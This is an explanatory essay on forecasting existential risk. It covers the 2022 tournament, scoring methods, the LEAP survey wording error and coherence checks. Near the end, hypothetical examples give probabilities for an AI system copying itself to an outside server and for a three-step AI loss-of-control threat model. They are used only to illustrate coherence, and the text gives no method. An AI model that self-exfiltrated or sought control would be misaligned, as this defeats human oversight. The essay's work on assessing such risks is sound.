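The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, biological threats, nuclear war and climate change. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were domain experts, typically from universities, research laboratories and think tanks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) counts 59 questions and the institute counts 172, presumably because many questions covered several dates.

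Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined separate online groups of superforecasters and experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of debate and revision. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for explanations that would persuade others to change their views "in the right direction".

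The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates, and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. For questions about later dates, they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, because waiting until as late as 2100 to pay the winners was impractical.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The reader suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists consider AI a leading threat to humanity.

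### The forecasts for 2100

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The AI extinction question also counted a fall in the population to below 5,000. These are the median forecasts for 2100, and the experts in the last two rows are the AI experts:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
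| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' forecast was 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and nearly eight times theirs for extinction. Dividing each group's extinction forecast by its catastrophe forecast roughly estimates how likely the group thought an AI catastrophe was to kill nearly everyone, which was about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. So the groups disagreed much more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe than about whether a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone.

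Probabilities this small are hard to measure. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the organisers asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when they asked for odds. In a reply to comments on the announcement, an employee of the institute expected experts and superforecasters to be less sensitive to the wording, but nobody had yet tested this. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of unlikely events, so the figures might be too high or too low.

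Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that debate would combine the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to produce good shared predictions. But after four months of discussion, neither group had moved the other much. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on distant questions, where they were less likely to be embarrassed by a bad score. It found that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

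That pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits the view that AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable than people. Someone with that view would make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100 without any bias. The format may also have made persuasion difficult for everyone. In comments on the announcement, several participants complained about slow written exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates. One said he usually waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten his own reasoning by the time it came.

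### The first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled. They concerned bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall.

The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. If accuracy follows a bell curve, someone 0.18 standard deviations above the median is more accurate than about 57% of people. Two groups of about 85 people can easily differ by this much through luck. If their scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is

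√(1/85 + 1/85) ≈ 0.15

and the usual 95% margin of error is about 0.3 in either direction. So a real difference of 0.4 standard deviations in favour of the leading group would also be compatible with the result, as would a small difference in favour of the other. The margin would be wider still for smaller groups.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants with educated members of the public and with two simple algorithms. The public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at around the 3rd percentile. But individual participants failed to beat the algorithm that predicted no change or the one that extrapolated the current trend.

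The institute says the algorithms did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly, or unlikely events that didn't happen. A participant who gives every dramatic event a low probability will score well on those events, and will probably also give a low chance of extinction. This could make scepticism about extinction look like a sign of skill, or hide a real tendency for better forecasters to worry more about extinction.

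Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual performance. It did so because individual errors partly cancel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average squared error of a forecast is 4, of which 1 comes from a mistake that everyone shares and 3 from mistakes that are independent between people. The average of 80 forecasts then has an expected squared error of

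1 + 3 ÷ 80 ≈ 1.04

and a median works in much the same way. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change algorithm, but none that they beat trend extrapolation.

Adding more forecasters doesn't remove a mistake they share. Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about two technologies, and the experts were further off. Superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

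### Four surprises about AI

On AI, both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Three of the questions asked about scores on standard tests of AI systems: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects; and QuALITY, questions about long passages of text. Another asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened:

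| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.30 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.47 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.16 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.74 |

If the outcomes were independent, the overall likelihood ratio would be

2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 × 3.74 ≈ 65

in favour of the experts. A reader who began at even odds between the two groups' pictures of AI progress would now be more than 98% confident in the experts'.

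But the outcomes were not independent, because larger models, more computing power and better training methods improve performance in both mathematics and reading. A forecaster who learns that models did surprisingly well on MATH should be less surprised by a high score on MMLU.

Suppose a single number measured AI progress, and each outcome happened when that number passed its own threshold. The olympiad gold, which both groups considered least likely, would have the highest threshold, so AI systems that reached it would already have passed the others. The chance of all four outcomes would then equal the chance of the olympiad gold alone, which was 8.6% for experts and 2.3% for superforecasters. The likelihood ratio would be only 3.7.

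Real progress is less tidy, so a better model leaves some room for chance on each question. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI progress is either fast or slow. Each outcome has an 80% chance if progress is fast and a 5% chance if it is slow, and the outcomes are otherwise independent. Experts give fast progress a 25% chance and superforecasters give it 6%. Experts therefore give each outcome a probability of

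0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.05 ≈ 24%

and superforecasters give it 9.5%. These are close to the two groups' actual averages across the four questions, 24.6% and 9.7%. As the outcomes come in, the likelihood ratio in favour of the experts grows like this:

| Outcomes so far | If counted as independent | With fast progress as a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 4.2 |
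| 4 | 39.1 | 4.2 |

After two surprises, superforecasters in this model are already fairly sure that progress is fast, so they give the remaining outcomes nearly the same probabilities as the experts do. The third and fourth questions therefore add almost nothing to the ratio. Its final value of 4.2 is close to 25 ÷ 6, the ratio between the two groups' original probabilities of fast progress. Ten more benchmarks of the same kind would barely change it.

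A ratio of about 4 is still useful evidence. But the true figure depends on how closely each group thought the outcomes were linked, and we can't work that out from the four separate probabilities. The institute also scored other indicators of AI progress, and picking out these four because their results were surprising favours whoever made the more dramatic forecasts.

The experts may also have done better because people who work on AI know how quickly benchmark scores are improving and how much computing power laboratories plan to use. An expert who considers AI harmless has the same advantage. The result is therefore good evidence that AI specialists understood AI progress better than generalists did, but it doesn't directly test any threat model.

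### From faster progress to extinction

For AI to cause extinction, people must first build advanced AI, and that AI must then turn out to be deadly. The benchmark results are mainly evidence about how soon advanced AI might arrive. The more the disagreement was about timing, the more these results should change anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

A survey that the institute ran after the tournament gives some idea. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, meaning cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy just as profoundly. It then asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The table compares the answers with the same people's forecasts of AI-caused extinction in the tournament, so its first row differs slightly from the earlier medians:

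| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament forecast, caused by AI | 0.225% | 2% |
| If artificial general intelligence exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

If we assume that AI could cause extinction only after general intelligence arrives by 2070, then dividing the first row by the second gives the chance of its arrival. That comes to about 23% for superforecasters and 33% for experts. The experts' forecast of extinction was 8.9 times the superforecasters', which splits into two factors:

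8.9 ≈ 1.5 for the arrival of advanced AI × 6 for its danger

So the disagreement was much more about how dangerous general intelligence would be than about when it would arrive. If the superforecasters accepted the experts' 33% chance that it would arrive by 2070 and changed nothing else, their estimate of extinction would rise from 0.225% to about 0.33%, still a sixth of the experts' figure. Even if they became certain it would arrive by then, their estimate would go no higher than 1%.

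This arithmetic is rough because medians don't divide as neatly as one person's probabilities, only 23 AI experts answered the conditional question, and the survey defined extinction more loosely than the tournament did. People's estimates of danger might also depend on how fast AI arrives, since rapid progress leaves less time to make it safe. A superforecaster who learned that progress was faster than expected might reasonably raise both factors, though the benchmark results alone don't show how much to raise the second.

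Beliefs about danger also seem to reflect more than beliefs about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biological threats and nuclear war. Perhaps they thought that societies break down easily, or doubted that governments would respond well in a crisis. Checking how accurately they forecast a mathematics score would hardly test either belief.

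### Comparing accuracy with beliefs about risk

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared individuals, because group averages don't show the differences within each group. It divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the quarters' median risk estimates for 2100. It also calculated the correlation between accuracy and participants' estimates of several long-run risks. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no straight-line relationship. All of these correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-run estimates are most credible.

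One possible reason is that forecasts of the next few years and forecasts of extinction depend on different beliefs. Karger and colleagues found that the most worried participants gave extreme forecasts only about the long run, which supports this explanation. If Anna and Ben expect nearly the same events before 2025, more questions about those years won't help a reader choose between their threat models.

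Another possibility is that accuracy and beliefs are related, but 38 questions are too few to reveal it. Luck has a large effect on a short record, which makes correlations look smaller than they are.

Suppose each participant's score is the sum of their true skill and luck. Luck has nothing to do with their beliefs about extinction, so it doesn't change how skill and belief vary together. But it does spread the scores out more, and a correlation divides the shared variation by the spread of each measure. The correlation that researchers observe is therefore smaller than the true one. If reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that isn't noise, then

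observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of beliefs)

Take an invented case in which the true correlation is 0.3, the scores have a reliability of 0.4 and the stated beliefs have a reliability of 0.9. The observed correlation would average

0.3 × √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18

A reliability of 0.4 is plausible for a record of this length. In the Good Judgment Project, with about a hundred questions a year, the year-to-year correlation in accuracy was 0.65. A standard formula for the reliability of a shorter test, applied to 38 questions, gives

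0.38 × 0.65 ÷ (1 − 0.62 × 0.65) ≈ 0.41

The 0.9 for beliefs may be too high, since the public's answers changed so much with the wording. A lower figure would shrink the observed correlation further.

Noise alone doesn't fully explain the result, though. With 169 participants, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1 ÷ √166 ≈ 0.08, so an observed correlation is statistically significant at about 0.15. If the true correlation were 0.3, the expected observed correlation would be 0.18, and researchers would get a significant result about two times in three. An observed correlation close to zero would therefore be mild evidence that the true correlation is below 0.3. If the observed correlation were exactly zero, its 95% margin of 0.15 in either direction would correspond to a true correlation between about −0.25 and 0.25.

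### Why the mix of subjects matters

That calculation assumes that accuracy on all 38 questions measures one relevant skill. But the questions covered several subjects, and someone who understands AI may know little about the price of hydrogen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the overall score is an average of four unrelated and equally variable scores, for AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. If only skill at forecasting AI is related to beliefs about AI risk, with a correlation of 0.3, then averaging the four scores halves it:

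0.3 ÷ √4 = 0.15

The same amount of noise as before would reduce a correlation of 0.15 to 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09. With 169 participants, researchers would get a significant result only about one time in five. They would need nearly a thousand participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation.

Errors on different topics can also cancel. Experts were less wrong than superforecasters about AI but more wrong about carbon capture and hydrogen. Someone who expects every new technology to advance quickly would score better on the AI questions and worse on the climate ones, and might end with an average score. If such people also worry more about AI, higher estimates of risk would go with better accuracy on AI and worse accuracy on climate technology, and the overall correlation between accuracy and risk estimates could be zero.

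Scoring only the AI questions would avoid this problem but create another. These questions are few, and many reflect the same burst of progress, so the scores would mostly show who had expected fast progress in 2022. The scores might then correlate with beliefs about AI risk simply because people who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to worry about it, even if they had misjudged the danger.

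The null result is therefore fairly good evidence against a strong link between general forecasting skill and beliefs about extinction, at least among people like these participants. It is much weaker evidence about skill at forecasting AI. A modest correlation would not have settled much either. If the true correlation were 0.3, we would expect a forecaster one standard deviation more accurate than average to differ from the average belief by only 0.3 standard deviations, and there would still be many accurate forecasters among both sceptics and worriers.

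### The questions for 2030

A much larger set of questions will resolve in 2030. If the first record was too short to show a correlation between accuracy and beliefs about extinction, one should begin to appear as more questions resolve. The correlation should stay near zero if forecasts over a few years depend on different beliefs from forecasts of extinction.

The extra questions will reduce noise, but slowly. Doubling the record to 76 questions of the same quality would raise the reliability of the scores in the earlier example from 0.4 to

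2 × 0.4 ÷ (1 + 0.4) ≈ 0.57

and the observed correlation from 0.18 to about 0.22. Questions that depend on the same underlying trend would add less.

The content of the new questions may matter more than their number. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The likelihood ratio will be 9 in favour of the experts if he does, and 0.99 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 1.09 in favour of the superforecasters if he doesn't. The result could therefore count heavily against the superforecasters' view of progress but only very slightly for it, and it depends on one person's judgement.

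Other questions cover the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, American spending on computer research, and the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services. These test whether better AI is changing the economy, which benchmark scores can't show. Anna and Ben may both expect high scores on mathematics tests but disagree about how quickly businesses will hand work over to AI. If Anna's threat model requires AI to take over much of the economy first, these questions test that step, but not whether the AI systems doing the work would turn against people.

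The institute also plans to compare accuracy on the 2024 questions with accuracy on those for 2030 and, later, 2050. This would test whether the same people forecast well over short and long periods, without involving extinction. If accuracy in 2024 is a poor guide to accuracy in 2030, there will be even less reason to rely on it for 2100. A close match would support giving accurate forecasters more weight on questions a few years further ahead, but 2100 would still be 70 years beyond the last scored outcome.

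## Questions settled by a panel: scoring forecasts that events will not settle

In the extinction tournament, participants earned rewards for predicting one another's forecasts about distant dates. A question like "What will the other group's median forecast be?" is panel-settled, meaning its answer depends on what a group of people will say rather than on an event in the world. Organisers can settle it within days.

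Murphy's calibration error and resolution both require f, the share of occasions when the event happened. For human extinction, nobody will ever have a useful f. A panel's opinion can replace it only if we assume something about how that opinion relates to the truth.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, set out the method that the tournament later used:

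1. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two groups that can't communicate.
2. Everyone forecasts the same questions, knowing how the scoring works.
3. The organisers take the median forecast of each group.
4. Each forecaster earns a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between their forecast and the other group's median.

The prize doesn't depend on whether the event happens, which removes the financial incentive to forecast 0% for extinction.

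A forecaster who wants the prize has to work out what other people will say, so careful research helps her only if she expects them to do it too. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three agree. It is an equilibrium for all three to say 500 million, meaning that none of them can gain by changing their answer alone, but it is also an equilibrium for all three to say zero.

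The lazy equilibria disappear under certain conditions. At least one forecaster must always do the serious work, and the others must know this, though they don't need to know who it is. The prize must be worth the effort, and everyone must expect serious work to lead to the same answer.

Telling the truth requires more. In the mathematical model that Karger and colleagues use, each forecaster has one independent, unbiased clue about the truth and no other information. The clue is her best guess of the truth and also of the average forecast, so she can state it honestly and still expect to do well. But suppose she thinks the others are biased. If she gives weight α to being right and weight π to matching them, her best forecast is

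own belief + π ÷ (π + α) × expected bias of the others

Suppose she believes a disease will kill 300,000 people, expects the others to guess 60,000 too low, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. She should then say 300,000 − ¾ × 60,000 = 255,000.

The model also leaves out information that everyone shares, which can pull forecasts away from people's beliefs even if nobody is biased. Suppose everyone knows a published estimate of 1% for some disaster, and each person's belief lies halfway between that estimate and their own private evidence. Anna's private evidence points to 5%, so she believes 3%. She therefore expects other people's private evidence to average 3% and their beliefs to average 2%. If she wants only the prize, she should say 2%. If she expects the others to make the same adjustment, she should say 1.5%. Repeating this reasoning lowers her forecast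 to 1.25% and eventually to 1%, which reflects none of her private evidence.

Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%. This works for facts people can look up, but less well for private judgement, such as an engineer's sense of how easy a powerful AI system would be to control.

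In their 2022 proposal for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues warn that the method fails if forecasters can guess one another's opinions without studying the question. This is a serious problem for AI risk, because the institute has published the tournament's medians of 0.38% and 3%, and anyone can now predict a similar group's answer by repeating them.

### Two tests of the method

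In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online volunteers and 17 superforecasters to predict ten quantities about two weeks ahead, including oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned the volunteers to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes, another competed to match the superforecasters, and a control group entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. Participants gave a middle estimate and four other points of their probability distribution. The table gives median errors on a standardised scale, where lower is better:

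| Group | Error of middle estimate | Error over all five points |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for matching outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Volunteers who tried to match the superforecasters gave middle estimates about as accurate as those of volunteers who tried to match the outcomes. Over all five points, the first group did slightly worse, and the difference was statistically significant. Both groups beat the control group.

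The middle estimates nearly tied, but the difference of 0.01 has a margin of error of about 0.14 if the reported standard errors of 0.05 apply to these medians. That margin is equal to most of the 0.19 by which paying for outcomes improved on the control group. Karger and colleagues also told the volunteers that aiming for accuracy was the best way to match the superforecasters, so the experiment didn't test whether people would discover this themselves. The questions concerned familiar quantities with plenty of recent data, which gave everyone a good starting point.

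The second test was closer to the method's intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19 that year, both as things stood and under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams couldn't communicate, but their rankings of the policies by lives saved had a correlation of 0.83.

The forecasters agreed but could still be wrong. Their median forecast for total deaths without any new policy was about 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. Nobody can score the policy forecasts this way, because the government didn't adopt those policies then. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the low rank of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. But the forecasters expected a three-week stay-at-home order to save more lives than any other single policy, while several later studies found only weak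 evidence for such orders.

After the tournament, 12 of the 19 people who completed a survey said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and that their answers differed from their true beliefs by about 15% on average. Some had expected the other team to be biased, and others had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it might be wrong.

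### Insight into the risk or into the group

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that, in the extinction tournament, the people who were best at predicting other participants' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. One explanation is that people with better judgement worry less. Some evidence links skill at predicting other forecasters' views to accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this extends to long-range ones.

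But the same pattern can appear when nobody has any insight into the risk. Suppose nine people give these probabilities of extinction:

0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4%, 1%, 3%, 10%, 30%

The median forecast is 0.4%. People often assume that others think as they do, so suppose each person predicts a median halfway between their own forecast and the true median. The person at 30% predicts 15.2%, an error of 14.8 percentage points, while the people at 0.1% are off by 0.15 points. The five best predictors are those with the lowest forecasts. Their median forecast is 0.2%, compared with 6.5% for the other four.

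The result would be the same if the true risk were 30%. It arises because forecasts of unlikely events can't go far below the median but can go far above it, so most people with unusual views have high estimates. Measuring errors as ratios instead of percentage points would weaken the effect. We don't know how much of the tournament's result this effect explains, but until someone rules it out, the tournament's result is poor evidence about the risk.

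A panel with a shared bias can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Suppose the true chance of an event is 10% and the panel's median is 2%. Anna forecasts 10% and Ben forecasts 2%. Against the panel's median, Anna's squared error is 0.08² = 0.0064 and Ben's is zero. Against the actual outcome, Anna's expected Brier score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and Ben's is 0.09 + 0.0064 = 0.0964. The panel therefore puts Ben ahead by 0.0064, the same margin by which Anna's expected score is better.

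The score also depends on the choice of panel. A forecaster who gives AI extinction a 0.4% chance scores very well against the superforecasters' median and poorly against the AI experts'. The two groups were about equally accurate on the first 38 questions, so we can't use their records to choose between them.

We could use a panel's medians to calculate all three of Murphy's terms (calibration error, resolution and uncertainty) if we made one strong assumption. For each probability Anna gives, such as 20%, the panel's medians on those questions would have to average out to the frequency with which the events will happen. The panel's average could then replace f in each group, and its overall average could replace the base rate in the usual formula. Without that assumption, the same calculation only describes how Anna's forecasts relate to the panel's.

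Researchers can check the assumption on short-range questions. In the 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues recommend asking people to forecast an event and to predict the other group's forecast. Once the outcome is known, researchers can see whether the people who predicted the group well also predicted the event well. Karger and colleagues expect predictions of other people's forecasts to lose accuracy more slowly over time than direct forecasts do, but they say nobody yet knows how quickly the link between the two kinds of accuracy weakens. They also warn that agreement between teams may come from shared misconceptions.

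### The 23% chance of rapid progress

A panel can also settle questions about what has happened when people may disagree about how to describe it. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025 with over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks.

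The institute asked experts what percentage of panelists in 2030 would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Their average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. In November 2025 the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

But an expected share of votes isn't a probability. The expected share is

chance of rapid progress × share who choose "rapid" if it happens + chance of slower progress × share who choose "rapid" anyway

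Two people can expect the same share while disagreeing about AI, as in this invented example:

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 10% | 30% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | 86% | 65% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | 16% | 5% |
| Expected share | 8.6% + 14.4% = 23% | 19.5% + 3.5% = 23% |

Ben thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as Anna does, but they give the same answer because Anna expects the panel to be more easily impressed. Their answers would reveal their probabilities directly only if they both believed the panel would be unanimous and right.

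The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute uses squared error, so Anna's best answer is the probability-weighted average of the possible shares, 23%. Under absolute error, her best answer would be the median, 16%, because she thinks that share is 90% likely.

Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, first spotted the mistake. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, then set out how the institute had mixed up three questions. The survey asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid". A footnote in the institute's report described the answers as the probability that panelists would choose "rapid", and the main text described them as the probability that progress would be rapid.

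Titotal argues that if the people running the survey could confuse these questions, respondents probably did too. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and didn't repeat at the end what respondents had to predict. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread it.

The institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers also defended the question, saying they wanted one they could score, since people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Karger argued that the format separates a person's views from those of the panel, so someone who would stubbornly call any future "rapid" could still usefully predict how his peers will vote. He also said the mistake had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested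 on several pieces of evidence.

In reply, titotal accepts that the other findings may well stand, but says that one number can't separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the panel. The article proposes asking directly for the probability of rapid progress, then asking separately how the panel will vote. That would be better, because the new wording describes the question accurately but can't show which question each respondent answered. The 23% might mix some respondents' probabilities with others' expected vote shares.

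Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher, which left no option for people who expected less. The institute agreed to say more clearly that the question asked for the best match. A vote for "slow" in 2030 could therefore mean either that the slow scenario had come true or that progress had fallen far short of it.

If the institute repeats such questions, it will be able to measure how well people predict the panel's votes. We could estimate the calibration or resolution of their forecasts of AI progress only if they stated probabilities of progress and we assumed that the panel's votes describe progress correctly.

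### A majority vote on artificial general intelligence

The Forecasting Research Institute worded a later question differently. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. A majority will either agree by then or not, so the answer is a real probability, and the Brier and log scores apply in the usual way.

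The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The institute also asked when this would happen if it did, and the median years were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' answers don't imply a 50% chance by 2050. Treating the medians as one person's forecasts gives

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

by 2050. The experts gave 2065 as the year by which they were 75% confident, if it happened at all, so the overall chance by then is 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. Their overall median therefore falls between 2050 and 2065.

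The probability of a majority vote can still differ from the probability that artificial general intelligence will exist. Suppose Anna is 85% sure that it will exist before 2100. She gives the majority a 90% chance of recognising it if it does, and a 20% chance of announcing it by mistake if it doesn't. Her answer should be

0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 79.5%

The gap is small because she trusts the majority, and it would grow if she thought the definition was ambiguous. The institute required a commercially available system. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system had to outperform the 90th percentile of human professionals on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. But a footnote in the institute's summary describes a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, without mentioning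 cost. Panelists who applied different versions could vote differently about the same system.

Few of today's panelists will still be answering surveys in the 2090s, so the outcome also depends on who replaces them. If forecasters answer many questions about how a panel's majority will vote, researchers can calculate all three of Murphy's terms for those forecasts. To apply the results to forecasts of artificial general intelligence itself, researchers have to assume that the majority is right.

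### Rewarding honest answers

Other methods of peer prediction ask people for their own opinion and for a prediction of what others will say. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Part of the score rewards accurate predictions of other people's answers. The rest rewards giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an opinion = ln(actual share who gave it ÷ average predicted share)

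The average here is a geometric mean, which comes from averaging the logarithms of the predictions. Honest answers tend to score better because people reasonably take their own opinion as evidence that others share it. Suppose everyone on a large panel starts out thinking that an opinion is equally likely to be common (held by 60% of people) or rare (held by 20%). Anna holds it, so by Bayes' rule she puts the chance that it is common at 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. She therefore expects 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% of people to hold it. People who don't hold it expect 33%.

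If the opinion is common, the average prediction is about 43% and Anna scores ln(0.6 ÷ 0.43) ≈ 0.34 for stating it. If it is rare, the average prediction is about 36% and she scores ln(0.2 ÷ 0.36) ≈ −0.59. Her expected score is

0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59 ≈ 0.11

If she denied holding the opinion, her expected score would be −0.19. Someone who doesn't hold it can expect a score of 0.05 for answering honestly and −0.28 for lying.

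Choice-matching, a related method by Jakša Cvitanić and colleagues, bases part of a respondent's score on how well people who chose the same answer predicted everyone's answers. Someone who lies about their opinion is scored partly on the predictions of people who see the world differently, whom they expect to predict less well.

Both methods assume that respondents began with the same beliefs about how common the different opinions were, which is doubtful for people who have argued about AI risk for years and know which side their colleagues are on. Karger and colleagues cite experiments by Morgan Frank and co-authors in which the truth serum made answers to online surveys more honest. But if everyone on a panel sincerely believes that extinction has a 0.4% chance, the truth serum rewards them for saying so whatever the true chance is. It therefore can't estimate any of Murphy's three terms.

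### Checking forecasts against each other

Coherence checks, which need only one forecaster, test whether a set of forecasts obeys the laws of probability. For example, the chance that A and B both happen can't exceed the chance that A happens. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that an AI system will copy itself to an outside server by 2030, and a 50% chance that one will do so and stay active for a month. We can tell before 2030 that these forecasts can't both be right.

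Correcting them is certain to help. The closest coherent pair is 40% and 40%, and it has a lower total squared error in every possible outcome:

| What happens | Forecasts of 30% and 50% | Forecasts of 40% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| No system copies itself | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |
| One does, but none stays active for a month | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| One does and stays active | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

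The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that any incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent replacement that does better in this way. The check also reveals something about calibration. If a forecaster made this pair of forecasts many times, their calibration error would be at least

½ × 0.1² + ½ × 0.1² = 0.01

because the second event can never be more frequent than the first. But this is only a minimum. For a coherent forecaster the minimum is zero, and the true calibration error could still be large. Coherence alone gives no estimate of resolution. Someone who gives every event a 50% chance and its opposite a 50% chance will pass many checks without knowing anything about the world.

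Whether coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate in practice is a separate question. Language models are convenient for studying it because they can answer thousands of related questions without remembering their earlier answers. In one recent test, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, to answer forecasting questions. Its accuracy and calibration became competitive with those of much larger models on questions about events from May to August 2025, and its forecasts about the long-term future became much more consistent.

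So accuracy over a few months and consistency over longer periods improved together, which is encouraging. But this doesn't show that a more consistent model will usually be more accurate, or that the long-term forecasts became more accurate. The link might also weaken if developers trained models to pass consistency checks, since a model could learn to make its answers agree without learning anything about the events.

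Coherence checks on threat models are most useful when the argument has several steps. Suppose Anna gives a 60% chance that people will build AI capable of taking control by 2100, a 50% chance that such AI would try, and a 40% chance that the attempt would succeed. That implies at least a 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12% chance of loss of control, so her estimates are inconsistent if she also puts the overall chance at 3%. Ben agrees with her first step but gives the others 10% and 5%, which implies 0.3%, and his overall estimate is also 0.3%, so he passes the check. Anna could pass too by raising her overall estimate to 12%, but the two would then differ by a factor of 40, and we could not tell from coherence alone which of them was closer to the truth.

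## Yudkowsky's record and his bet with Christiano

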